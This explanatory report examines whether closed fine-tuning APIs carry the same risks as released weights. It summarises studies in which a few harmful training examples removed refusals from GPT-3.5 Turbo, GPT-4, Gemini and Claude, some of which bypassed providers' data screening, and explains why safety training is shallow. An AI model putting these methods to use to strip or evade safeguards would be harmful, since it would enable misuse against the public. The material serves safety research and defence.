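# Do closed fine-tuning services carry the same risks as released model weights?

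## What can a customer of a closed fine-tuning service do?

In a closed fine-tuning service, a company trains its AI model further on a customer's data and runs the altered model for that customer without handing it over. Businesses buy this to give a model a house style, teach it the vocabulary of a trade, or make it reliable at one narrow task. Google and Microsoft sell such services. OpenAI does too, but will take no new jobs from its remaining self-serve customers after early January 2027. In 2023, researchers showed that a customer could also use such a service to undo a model's safety training. Until then, discussion of this danger had mostly focused on models that anyone can download.

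### Weights, and who holds them

A language model turns the text it receives into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and ends with a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The weights are the learned numbers in that calculation, and a large model has billions of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a set of files that anyone with suitable computers could copy and run. Anyone who has a copy can also change it without needing anything from the developer.

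Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call a model open-weight when the public can download its weights, even if the training data and code stay private. Released weights are the weights of such a model. A closed model's weights stay with its developer or a contracted host. Customers reach the model over the network, usually through an API, the interface their software uses to send requests and receive answers. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models no outsider can use to models published with their data and code and no restrictions. Fine-tuning through an API is the fourth level, just below downloadable weights, and still counts as closed.

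After its first training on huge amounts of text, a model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers then train it to follow instructions, using example answers and ratings of its own attempts. The part of this work called safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Refusals come from the same weights as the model's other answers, not from a separate program, so further training can wear them away. A provider can also use filters to block harmful requests or answers, and those filters stay on the provider's machines whatever happens to the weights.

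### One job, from upload to endpoint

The customer uploads a text file of example conversations, each ending with the answer the model should give. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 examples and suggests starting with 50 good ones. The customer then chooses a starting model and a training method and submits the job. The provider's software checks the data before training begins, and at Microsoft the job fails if the software finds harmful content above a set severity.

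*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) includes the log of one fine-tuning job on GPT-4o mini, a small closed OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers submitted 14,624 harmless questions with answers and asked for five passes through them. The new model was ready about 42 minutes after training started. OpenAI's software then spent 13 minutes testing it against the company's usage policies before opening it for requests. Training a model cost $17.42 on one of the researchers' two datasets and $37.95 on the other, which held more text.

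When the job is done, OpenAI returns a model ID beginning with "ft:", which the customer's software uses in its requests in place of the ordinary model's name. Google gives its customers a model name and an endpoint, the network address that accepts requests for that one model. The worked example in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) described broadly the same arrangement when such services were new. The provider trains the model in its own private environment, opens an endpoint, and keeps both the original weights and the altered ones, so the customer never receives either.

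### What the training changes

During the job, the provider's software searches for a change to the weights that makes the customer's answers more probable. Qi and colleagues write the objective of supervised fine-tuning, the commonest kind, like this:

$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\; \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

The symbol θ stands for all the model's weights as the provider supplies them, after safety training. Fine-tuning changes these weights by Δθ, so the customer's version has weights θ + Δθ. The file holds m examples. In example i, sᵢ is the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation, such as "You are a pharmacy assistant"), uᵢ is the user's message, and aᵢ is the answer the customer wants. The expression p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ) is the probability that the customer's version produces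 exactly aᵢ when given sᵢ and uᵢ. Because a model writes one token at a time, this is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer.

The negative logarithm turns the probability of the wanted answer into a penalty, which is zero when the model is certain to give that answer and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The sum is the total penalty for the whole file, and "argmin" means the Δθ that makes this total smallest. Nobody can solve for that Δθ directly, so the software approaches it in small steps, using one batch of examples at a time.

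A toy example shows what a training step does. Suppose hospital pharmacy staff ask a model for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller, and the model can give only two answers: "Please ask a doctor", with probability 0.80, or the correct figure, with probability 0.20. A single weight w sets the probability of the correct figure to 1/(1 + e^(−w)), so w starts at −1.39. The pharmacy supplies one training pair, the question and the correct figure. The penalty is −log 0.20, or 1.61 with natural logarithms.

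For this formula, calculus tells us to raise w by the step size times the gap between the current probability and 1. The gap is 0.80, so with a step size of 1 the weight rises to −0.59 and the probability of the figure rises to 0.36. A second pass over the same pair raises the probability to 0.51. A third raises it to 0.63 and brings the penalty down to 0.46. Over the three passes, the probability of "Please ask a doctor" falls from 0.80 to 0.37, although that reply never appeared in the pharmacy's data. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so training the model towards an answer also trains it away from whatever it would otherwise have said, which is sometimes a refusal.

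Unlike the toy example, where w served only one question, a real model uses the same weights for all questions, so a change that makes it more forthcoming about doses may also make it more forthcoming about other things. The objective doesn't prevent this, because it has a term for each of the customer's examples and none for anything else. Unless the provider adds something to the objective, it doesn't measure whether the model still refuses what it used to refuse.

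Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper way to find Δθ. It freezes the original weights and trains pairs of much smaller matrices, whose products it adds to those weights. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* gives speed and price as the reasons for using LoRA, while Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists higher potential quality as an advantage of full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight.

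### Answers, preferences and graders

Preference fine-tuning uses the customer's judgement of which answer is better, whereas supervised fine-tuning requires the customer to write the right answers. In Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, each example consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as better. Training makes the better answer more probable and the other less probable. This suits qualities such as tone, which people recognise more easily than they can define.

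In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader instead of finished answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the grader as a simple rule or a second model that gives each answer a numerical score. The service samples several answers to each prompt, grades them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI warns that this method will not improve a model at a task where its success rate is zero. Google Cloud offers all three methods.

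The fine-tuning method affects what a provider has to inspect. A supervised fine-tuning file contains the behaviour the customer wants, written out in full. In reinforcement fine-tuning, much of that behaviour is specified in the grader, so the provider may learn little from the prompts alone.

### Who controls what

Customers mainly control the training data. In 2023, the only other setting Qi and colleagues could change on OpenAI's service was the number of passes through the training file. Customers of OpenAI and Microsoft can now also set the batch size (how many examples the software works through before each change to the weights) and a multiplier for the learning rate (how large each change is). Google's customers can choose an adapter size, which determines how many numbers the training may adjust. Microsoft also lets customers exclude particular answers in a conversation from the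 training and use one fine-tuned model as the starting point for another job.

Everything else is up to the provider, which decides which models customers may fine-tune, writes the training code, runs the checks and hosts the result. When Fraser and colleagues used OpenAI's service for research, they could not find out which training method it used or what safety measures came with it. Their fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o mini complied with fewer harmful requests than the original did, the reverse of what they had measured in two open-weight models. They could not separate the effect of the training from the effect of OpenAI's safeguards.

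OpenAI, however, could see what the researchers were doing. Partway through the experiment, it emailed them a warning that their account had broken its rules by generating political campaign material. Ten questions on political persuasion in the standard safety test they were running almost certainly triggered the warning, and they finished the work without them. No provider monitors someone who runs downloaded weights on their own computers in this way.

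### Marginal risk

Arguments about releasing weights often depend on marginal risk, the risk that one form of access adds beyond what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) examines how much released weights increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models and older technology such as web search. It surveys seven kinds of misuse, from disinformation to bioweapons, and finds that past studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk for most of them.

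The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights depends on the baseline, meaning what customers can already do with the model. If a developer's customers can only send requests, publishing the weights would add the ability to train refusals away. But if the developer also sells fine-tuning and customers can use it to remove refusals, that ability is already part of the baseline, and publication adds only any other risks. After listing the removal of safety training among the effects of released weights, Kapoor and colleagues remarked in passing that similar issues arise when a closed model allows fine-tuning.

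*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes much further, arguing that any model people can fine-tune has this weakness, so restricting released weights closes one route but leaves the more fundamental vulnerability in place. That argument is persuasive only if the two routes are about equally easy and lead to the same result. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that they are not equivalent, because removing protections is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public.

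Price looks like the weaker of those grounds. The paper's example of a cheap attack on released weights needed up to 200 dollars' worth of computing for a fairly large model, while Qi and colleagues spent less than one dollar on an attack through OpenAI's API. Irreversibility is harder to dispute because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never undo the release. A provider that finds it is hosting a dangerous fine-tuned model can switch off the endpoint.

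Letting the baseline settle the matter would also, awkwardly, give a developer with a badly guarded fine-tuning service less to answer for if it then published the weights, because its customers could already do so much harm. Bengio and colleagues warn of a related problem, in which each release adds an acceptable amount of risk but the total still becomes large. So it matters whether the baseline is fixed or the provider could lower it by guarding its service better.

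If a customer can remove a model's refusals without holding its weights, how much more risk does releasing the weights add?

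## How few harmful examples undo safety training through a commercial API?

In October 2023, Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten examples submitted to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Each example paired a harmful question with an answer that complied, and the job cost less than 20 cents. The model had refused almost every request in their safety test before fine-tuning, and it fully carried out almost nine in ten afterwards.

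### The experiment of October 2023

Qi and colleagues put GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat through the same training. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through the API. Llama-2-7b-Chat is a small model whose weights Meta had released, so they could train it directly, following Meta's recipe. Each model made five passes through 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. The examples came from Anthropic's collection of red-teaming conversations, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The researchers cut each conversation down to one question and one answer, and checked by hand that every example was harmful.

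For Llama-2, the ten examples made up a single batch, so five passes over them changed the weights only five times. The paper contrasts these ten examples with the thousands or millions of data points used in safety training.

The test consisted of 330 requests, none of which appeared in the training data. The researchers picked out 11 kinds of prohibited use from OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies and collected 30 requests for each. The prohibited uses range from malware, fraud and physical harm to political campaigning and tailored financial advice. The researchers left out legal advice and medical diagnosis, which the policies also restricted, because the models mostly complied with such requests before any fine-tuning.

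GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5. It was given the usage policy, the request and a scoring guide, and it explained its reasoning before giving a score. A 1 means the tested model refused or changed the subject. A 3 means it engaged with the request without clearly giving the user what they wanted, and a 5 means it did everything the request asked, clearly violating the policy. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. Every request used the same system prompt before and after fine-tuning, which told the model to do as users say, so the prompt cannot explain the change in harmfulness.

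| Model | Before fine-tuning | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed, trained through the API) | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat (released weights, trained directly) | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's fully harmful replies rose from 6 to 293 out of 330. Ten examples caused most of the damage to this model, and the dip at 50 examples is only six answers, too few to be meaningful. Llama-2 needed more training and levelled off somewhere between 10 and 50 examples. With 100 examples, the number of passes through the data made little difference to either model.

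The closed model ended up more compliant than the one with released weights in every column, even though OpenAI ran the training. But the two models differ in developer, ability and safety training, so this doesn't show that a fine-tuning service is more dangerous than released weights. GPT-4 also gives a score of 5 only to an answer that carries out the request, which a small model like this Llama may produce less often.

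The order also changes with the test. Qi and colleagues tried the models trained on 100 examples on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, and counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. This time Llama-2 had the higher success rate, 95.6% against 85.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On both tests, keeping GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights private gave no visible protection. OpenAI was already checking training files, but none of these experiments set off its checks. The researchers reported their results to the company before publishing them.

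A model that has lost its refusals is of little use to a criminal if it has also lost its general ability. Training on harmful examples reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's ability only slightly, and not on every task. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation marked out of 10, its score fell from 8.00 to 7.46 after training on 100 harmful examples, still well above the 6.86 of the largest Llama-2 chat model. On seven legal tasks, it got better at the three that called for free text and worse at the four with short fixed answers. When asked for ten court cases on fair use in copyright law, the altered model cited real ones, whereas the original made up hypothetical cases.

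### GPT-4 and the first filters

A month later, in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4, a stronger model than GPT-3.5 Turbo, would keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. As part of a red-teaming exercise with OpenAI, they trained it on 340 harmful examples and then gave it 59 held-out requests. The original GPT-4 gave harmful help with 4 of them (6.8%), and the fine-tuned version with 56 (94.9%). The four that the original answered were mild, and included requests for an article promoting gambling and an email promoting payday loans.

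One author generated these answers and another labelled them in a single-blind procedure, and this human labelling removes one worry about Qi and colleagues' figures. But two features of the test made the model more likely to fail. An answer counted as harmful even if it came with a warning, and the 59 requests came from the same pool as the training examples. The researchers therefore wrote 16 harder requests on subjects such as malware and theft. The fine-tuned GPT-4 answered ten of them straight away and the other six after some manipulation over several turns. The same manipulation did not work on the original model.

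GPT-4 also kept nearly all its ability. Its score fell from 82.0% to 81.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and from 37% to 35% on a set of school mathematics problems. Zhan and colleagues estimated that repeating the whole exercise would cost under $245, with over half going to people who write the harmful requests. They estimated OpenAI's training fee at about $63.

After hearing of these results, OpenAI began to filter some harmful prompts. Zhan and colleagues wrote that their training examples still got through. About a month later, in December 2023, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues reported in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* that the filter now blocked the same examples. A change to the filter in between would explain the difference.

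OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4 also rejected the sets of 10 and 100 openly harmful examples that Pelrine and colleagues submitted. The simplest form of the attack, submitting a handful of openly harmful examples, had stopped working on OpenAI's best model within about two months of the first paper.

Pelrine and colleagues measured a harmfulness rate of 89.6% on GPT-3.5 Turbo after fine-tuning it on ten examples, almost exactly what Qi and colleagues had found. But they worded their requests in a way that pushed the model towards complying, and it scored 63.7% before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning added 26 percentage points in their experiment and 87 in the earlier one, so the rates after fine-tuning are hard to interpret without the rates before it.

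### The count or the share

A real customer's file may hold thousands of harmless examples, but these do little to dilute a few harmful ones. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with between 1,000 and 100,000 harmless examples. For a given number of harmful examples, the amount of harmless data made hardly any difference to the attack's success. They found the same pattern when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API.

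In initial training, too, 250 bad documents were enough to cause an unwanted behaviour in models with 600 million weights and in models with 13 billion, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

This finding may not carry over exactly to the attack by Qi and colleagues, which removed refusals across the board. Souly and colleagues planted a hidden behaviour, in which the model complies with harmful requests only when a certain phrase is present and otherwise refuses as before. If the number of harmful examples is what matters, rather than their share of the file, a provider's rule that allows one bad example in a thousand gets weaker as customers' files get larger. It lets through one in a file of 1,000 and a hundred in a file of 100,000.

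### Newer closed models

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, has published the broadest measurements on later models. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, February 2025) covers GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune. Before fine-tuning, all three refused nearly every harmful request, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. Afterward, all three scored above 80% and rarely refused.

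*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, July 2025) extended the work to GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The most effective method brought nearly every model close to the top of the scale. The researchers bypassed the screening of training data at both OpenAI and Amazon, which hosted Claude 3 Haiku for fine-tuning.

Both studies' percentages are average scores on StrongREJECT, not harmfulness rates like those in the table. StrongREJECT is a test of 60 harmful requests in which a judge model first decides whether the tested model refused, then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. The average falls between 0 and 1. A model can get 0.8 by answering every request fairly well, or by answering four-fifths of them perfectly and refusing the rest.

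Most, but not all, of the 2023 findings held for these models. Customers could still remove refusals through the APIs of all three companies. The altered models mostly kept their abilities. Of the four OpenAI models tested on MMLU, three scored about as well as before and GPT-4.1 mini scored worse. Each job took more money and time than in 2023, about $50 and between one and a half and four hours, but that is still within almost anyone's reach. Newer models were no more resistant as a group, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was easier to compromise than Gemini 1.5 Flash.

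The ten-example result is less certain for newer closed models. The July paper used 100 harmful examples in its main experiments and tested ten only on two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Plain harmful data had also become less effective. When Murphy and colleagues trained GPT-4o on unmodified harmful questions and answers, it reached a StrongREJECT score of only about 0.35, and getting close to the maximum took a more elaborate method. Repeating the 2023 experiment on GPT-4o would probably have produced a model that helped with harmful requests some of the time.

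The February study also argues that a simple filter on the models' answers would have protected the three closed models against its attack, and it takes the absence of one as a sign that developers were barely trying. Such a filter would stop much of what the altered model wrote from reaching the customer, but it would not restore the refusals.

There is little more recent evidence. A brief literature search found no measurements of lost refusals for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 models or Amazon's Nova models, and none from 2026 for any closed model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an October 2025 study of automated auditing, also used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, noted in July 2025 that OpenAI offered reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini alongside supervised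 fine-tuning of GPT-4o. All the results on closed models described here come from supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show what a customer could do with reinforcement fine-tuning, which uses a grader instead of a file of answers.

Evidence about current models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash is therefore indirect, and the best of it comes from released weights. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ways of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had hardened against tampering. All 21 could be pushed above 0.74 on StrongREJECT while losing no more than a tenth of their score on a general knowledge test. The researchers had far more freedom than API customers do, since they could search 40 combinations of settings for each model and method, and could alter a model's internal calculations as well as its weights. Even so, the result makes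 it unlikely that newer safety training has solved the problem, because a developer with a method that worked would have every reason to use it on a model before releasing the weights.

### What a judge can get wrong

All these figures depend on how harmful answers are identified. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 examples, then checked its replies with several detectors. GPT-4 gave its worst score to 91.8% of the replies, and a search for stock refusal phrases found none in 90.9%. OpenAI's own moderation tool flagged only 10.3%, and two other widely used filters flagged less than 3% each. These three tools mainly detect abusive or explicit language, so they can miss a politely worded guide to fraud.

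The search for refusal phrases can count a safe answer as harmful and a harmful answer as a refusal. One test request asked for a scientific-looking article linking vaccines to autism. The model instead wrote an article explaining that research shows no such link, but the search counted it as harmful because it contained no apology. In another case, the model gave instructions for a cyberattack and added at the end that such attacks are illegal. The search counted this answer as a refusal because "illegal" was on its list of refusal phrases. GPT-4 judged both answers correctly.

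Four of the paper's authors also compared GPT-4's scores with their own on 400 answers. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was a moderate 0.539 on the full five-point scale and 0.792 when they reduced the scale to harmful or not harmful. The harmfulness rate counts only answers scored 5, so it depends on the five-point scale, where agreement was weaker. The scores are reliable enough to show that GPT-3.5 Turbo went from refusing to complying, but they are weak evidence of a real difference between rates of 87% and 92%.

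Later work shows that answers without a refusal are not always harmful. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a study of fine-tuned open-weight models, a check for refusals and a safety classifier disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful requests. In 92% of those disagreements, the answer contained no refusal but the classifier rated it safe. Counting every answer without a refusal as harmful would have overcounted harmful answers by nearly 9,000.

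Some of those safe answers may be nonsense, because fine-tuning can break a model as well as make it compliant. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of incoherent replies from fine-tuned models on which the safety judgment is unreliable. A judge can also overstate the danger. In the February 2025 work, one version of an open-weight DeepSeek model scored over 93% for harmfulness and refused only 1.7% of requests, making it the most dangerous version by those measures. When Murphy and colleagues read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning altogether and that the quality had dropped badly, so they reported a lower-scoring version instead. Hossain and colleagues set their limit on lost ability because a search for the highest harmfulness score can otherwise select models that agree to every request but give no useful help.

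Counting refusals can also make a model look safer than it is. In tests by Fraser and colleagues, GPT-4o mini answered fewer of the harmful requests than the open-weight models did. But after fine-tuning on harmless data, some of its answers were threatening or obscene, unlike those of the original model.

### Willingness, harm and knowledge

Even if the judge made no mistakes, a harmfulness rate of 90% would measure the model's willingness to answer harmful requests, not whether its answers would hurt anyone. Political campaigning and financial advice account for 60 of Qi and colleagues' 330 requests, and each of those counts as much as a request for malware. The researchers acknowledged that their assessment ignored how much harm an answer might do and that judging how realistic the harms were would take experts in each field.

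StrongREJECT scores answers on how specific and convincing they are, but Murphy and colleagues point out in their July paper that it does not check whether they are correct or complete. A detailed, confident recipe that would never work can therefore get full marks. They explain that nobody has a good replacement because researchers cannot try out harmful instructions in the real world, and a public answer key for the most dangerous questions would itself be a manual for causing harm. The MMLU scores are some reassurance that the altered models could still reason, but MMLU consists of ordinary exam questions, so it does not test whether their harmful answers are accurate.

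The pharmacy example in the previous section taught a model to prefer one of two replies it could already give, and the experiments suggest that something similar happens on a larger scale. Ten questions and answers cannot contain the information needed to satisfy 293 requests in 11 categories, and none of the test requests was among them. In a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, the team behind the October 2023 paper also concluded that fine-tuning had removed the guardrails and exposed existing behaviour, and had added nothing new.

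Zhan and colleagues' work on GPT-4 also supports this. They trained it on answers from Llama 2 70B, a weaker model, but it went on to give detailed answers to a weapons question that, they noted, open models of the time struggled with. GPT-4 must have had that knowledge in its weights already, rather than learning it from the training answers.

None of these studies measured dangerous knowledge directly before and after training, so the case is a strong inference. It applies to small training sets. A customer with thousands of expert documents might well teach a model something new, but would already have the documents.

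If fine-tuning releases only what a model already knows, the harm it can do depends on the model. In 2023, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo probably released little that a determined person couldn't find with a search engine. In February 2025, Murphy and colleagues still judged that models could cause harm, but not of a very different order from older threats. That judgement soon became outdated. A year later, Hossain and colleagues cited warnings from leading developers that their newest closed models might be crossing thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

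The FAR.AI researchers conclude from this that a company should assess a model as if it had no refusals before offering it for fine-tuning, and ask what it could do for someone who meant harm. They call this imagined version the model's "evil twin". The rule is strict and ignores whatever a provider's filters might catch, but it rightly focuses on what the model can do. If a developer has kept dangerous knowledge out of a model, which Hossain and colleagues mention as an alternative to refusals, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples can expose much less.

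## Why does safety training come undone, even with harmless data?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. In their 2023 paper, Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary instruction data, the kind a business might use to make a model more helpful. Both models became more willing to carry out harmful requests.

### One pass through ordinary data

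Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions with good answers. LLaVA-Instruct is a similar collection for questions about pictures, and the researchers used it only on Llama-2, which they connected to an image reader. They trained for one pass through each dataset, then tested each resulting model on the same 330 harmful requests as before. The table gives the harmfulness rates.

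| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after | Llama-2 before | Llama-2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates vary because each dataset has its own system prompt. Ten openly harmful examples weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training much more than either of these datasets did. Still, a customer who fine-tuned the model on Alpaca for one pass would have ended up with one that fully carried out almost a third of the harmful requests, without seeing anything harmful in the data.

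The training settings also mattered. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on Alpaca, it generally lost more of its safety with a higher learning rate or smaller batches, but extra passes through the data did not reliably increase the loss. The damage also varied by subject, with both models consistently weaker on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Safety training may have covered those subjects less thoroughly, though the researchers could not rule out that the cause was the text the models were first trained on.

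Fine-tuning on harmless data barely weakens some models' safety training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained two small open-weight models to summarise conversations. Llama-2-7B-Chat's share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, while Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT stayed at about 2%. Training on school mathematics problems didn't change either model's share much.

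Published fine-tuned models show a similar spread. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared a selection of them with the safety-trained models from the same families. Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 4.9 points lower on safety on average, but one scored 6 points higher, and the Qwen models tested showed no average drop. The 4.9-point figure overstates the accidental damage, because some of the eight were made unsafe on purpose and one was the original model from before any instruction training. Without that original model, the average drop is about 3 points.

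### Refusals in the first few words

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. In their 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues compared Llama and Gemma chat models with their base models, meaning the versions from before instruction and safety training. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer already written, and went through the answers one token at a time. At each position k they measured how far apart the two models' predictions of the next token were, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

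$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here x is the request, y with the subscript "<k" is the part of the answer before position k, and v ranges over every possible next token. The divergence is zero when the two models give each of these tokens the same probability.

Suppose someone asks how to break into a house, and the answer can only start with "I", as in "I cannot help", or "First", as in "First, find a window". The chat model gives these words probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the base model gives them 0.20 and 0.80, a divergence of 1.54. Ten words into a compliant answer, the chat model might give two candidate words probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, and the base model 0.68 and 0.32, a divergence of about 0.001. These numbers are invented, but in both model families the researchers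 found a large divergence over the first few tokens and a much smaller one afterwards.

A model like this can easily pass a safety test. The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. If safety training cuts the first probability from 0.80 to 0.01 and leaves the second at 0.90, the product falls from 0.72 to 0.009. But the model is still just as likely to continue a harmful answer once it has begun one, so later training can restore harmful answers just by making the opening likely again.

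Other measurements support this. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made its base model start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, even though that model had no safety training. People who begin by refusing rarely go on to help, and a model learns that pattern from ordinary text. Conversely, when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model gave a harmful answer in 42.1% of cases.

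The usual ways of training a model would produce this weakness. People who write example refusals put the refusal at the start, since nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer and then declines to finish it. When developers rate the model's own attempts instead, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces the later parts of a harmful answer, so the ratings have little effect on how it writes those parts.

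Fine-tuning on harmful examples has the most effect where safety training is weakest, at the start of the answer. The chat model gives a compliant opening a very low probability, so the penalty there is large and changes the weights a lot, as in the pharmacy example. The 2024 paper reports training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and testing it after every second update to the weights. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, with by far the largest changes in the first few tokens.

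With harmless data the link is less direct. Alpaca's responses start answering immediately, so the model practices helpful openings but never refusals. Qi and colleagues say only that the early tokens may play an important role. Their best evidence is that limiting how much training could change the model's predictions for the first five tokens kept the share of harmful answers at 3.2% after training on conversation summaries, compared with 23.4% after ordinary training. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) also reports that keeping the model's confidence steady on a small set of safety-related tokens prevented the loss of refusals.

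Shallow training is only part of the explanation. The researchers gave Llama-2 extra examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. This extended the effect of safety training further into the model's answers. The safety training then held up better against fine-tuning on harmless data but was still vulnerable to harmful data.

Not all safety training is shallow now. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current language models as shallow. But in *SAVeR$^2$* (November 2026), a method that trains a model to reason about safety produced large differences from the base model throughout its answers to harmful requests. This measurement doesn't show whether such a model would keep its refusals after a customer fine-tunes it.

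### A refusal signal inside the model

Another explanation looks at the calculation that comes before the first word. As a model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can average these lists over many harmful requests, H, and over many harmless ones, S, and subtract:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S} x(p)$$

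*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes how Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing a single "refusal direction" from a model's activations suppresses its refusals, and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. If refusal depends on a single direction, ordinary training could easily disturb it. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked this direction during ordinary instruction training in three models and found that it drifted in all of them, mostly early in training.

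Later work found that more than one direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions that control refusal instead of averaging activations. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found several that work independently, as well as cones in which every direction controls refusal.

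Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests that a model might decline, such as requests for help with crime, questions too vague to answer and tasks beyond its abilities. The directions were clearly different, with a typical similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. When the researchers removed the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests in the sets unrelated to safety.

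So refusal has several parts, but the ones that matter for safety are still few enough to be fragile. It is less clear whether they occupy a separate part of the weights. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models and found none. The changes to the weights that made a model safer also strengthened its useful behaviour, and the parts of the weights linked to safety overlapped with everything else the model had learned. This need not contradict the work on directions. A small set of weights could be vital to both refusal and other tasks, in which case a customer's training would probably change them.

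*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of harmless data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples, and the share of unsafe answers to the 330 harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Their explanation is that the model still detects harmful requests after fine-tuning, but detecting one no longer triggers a refusal.

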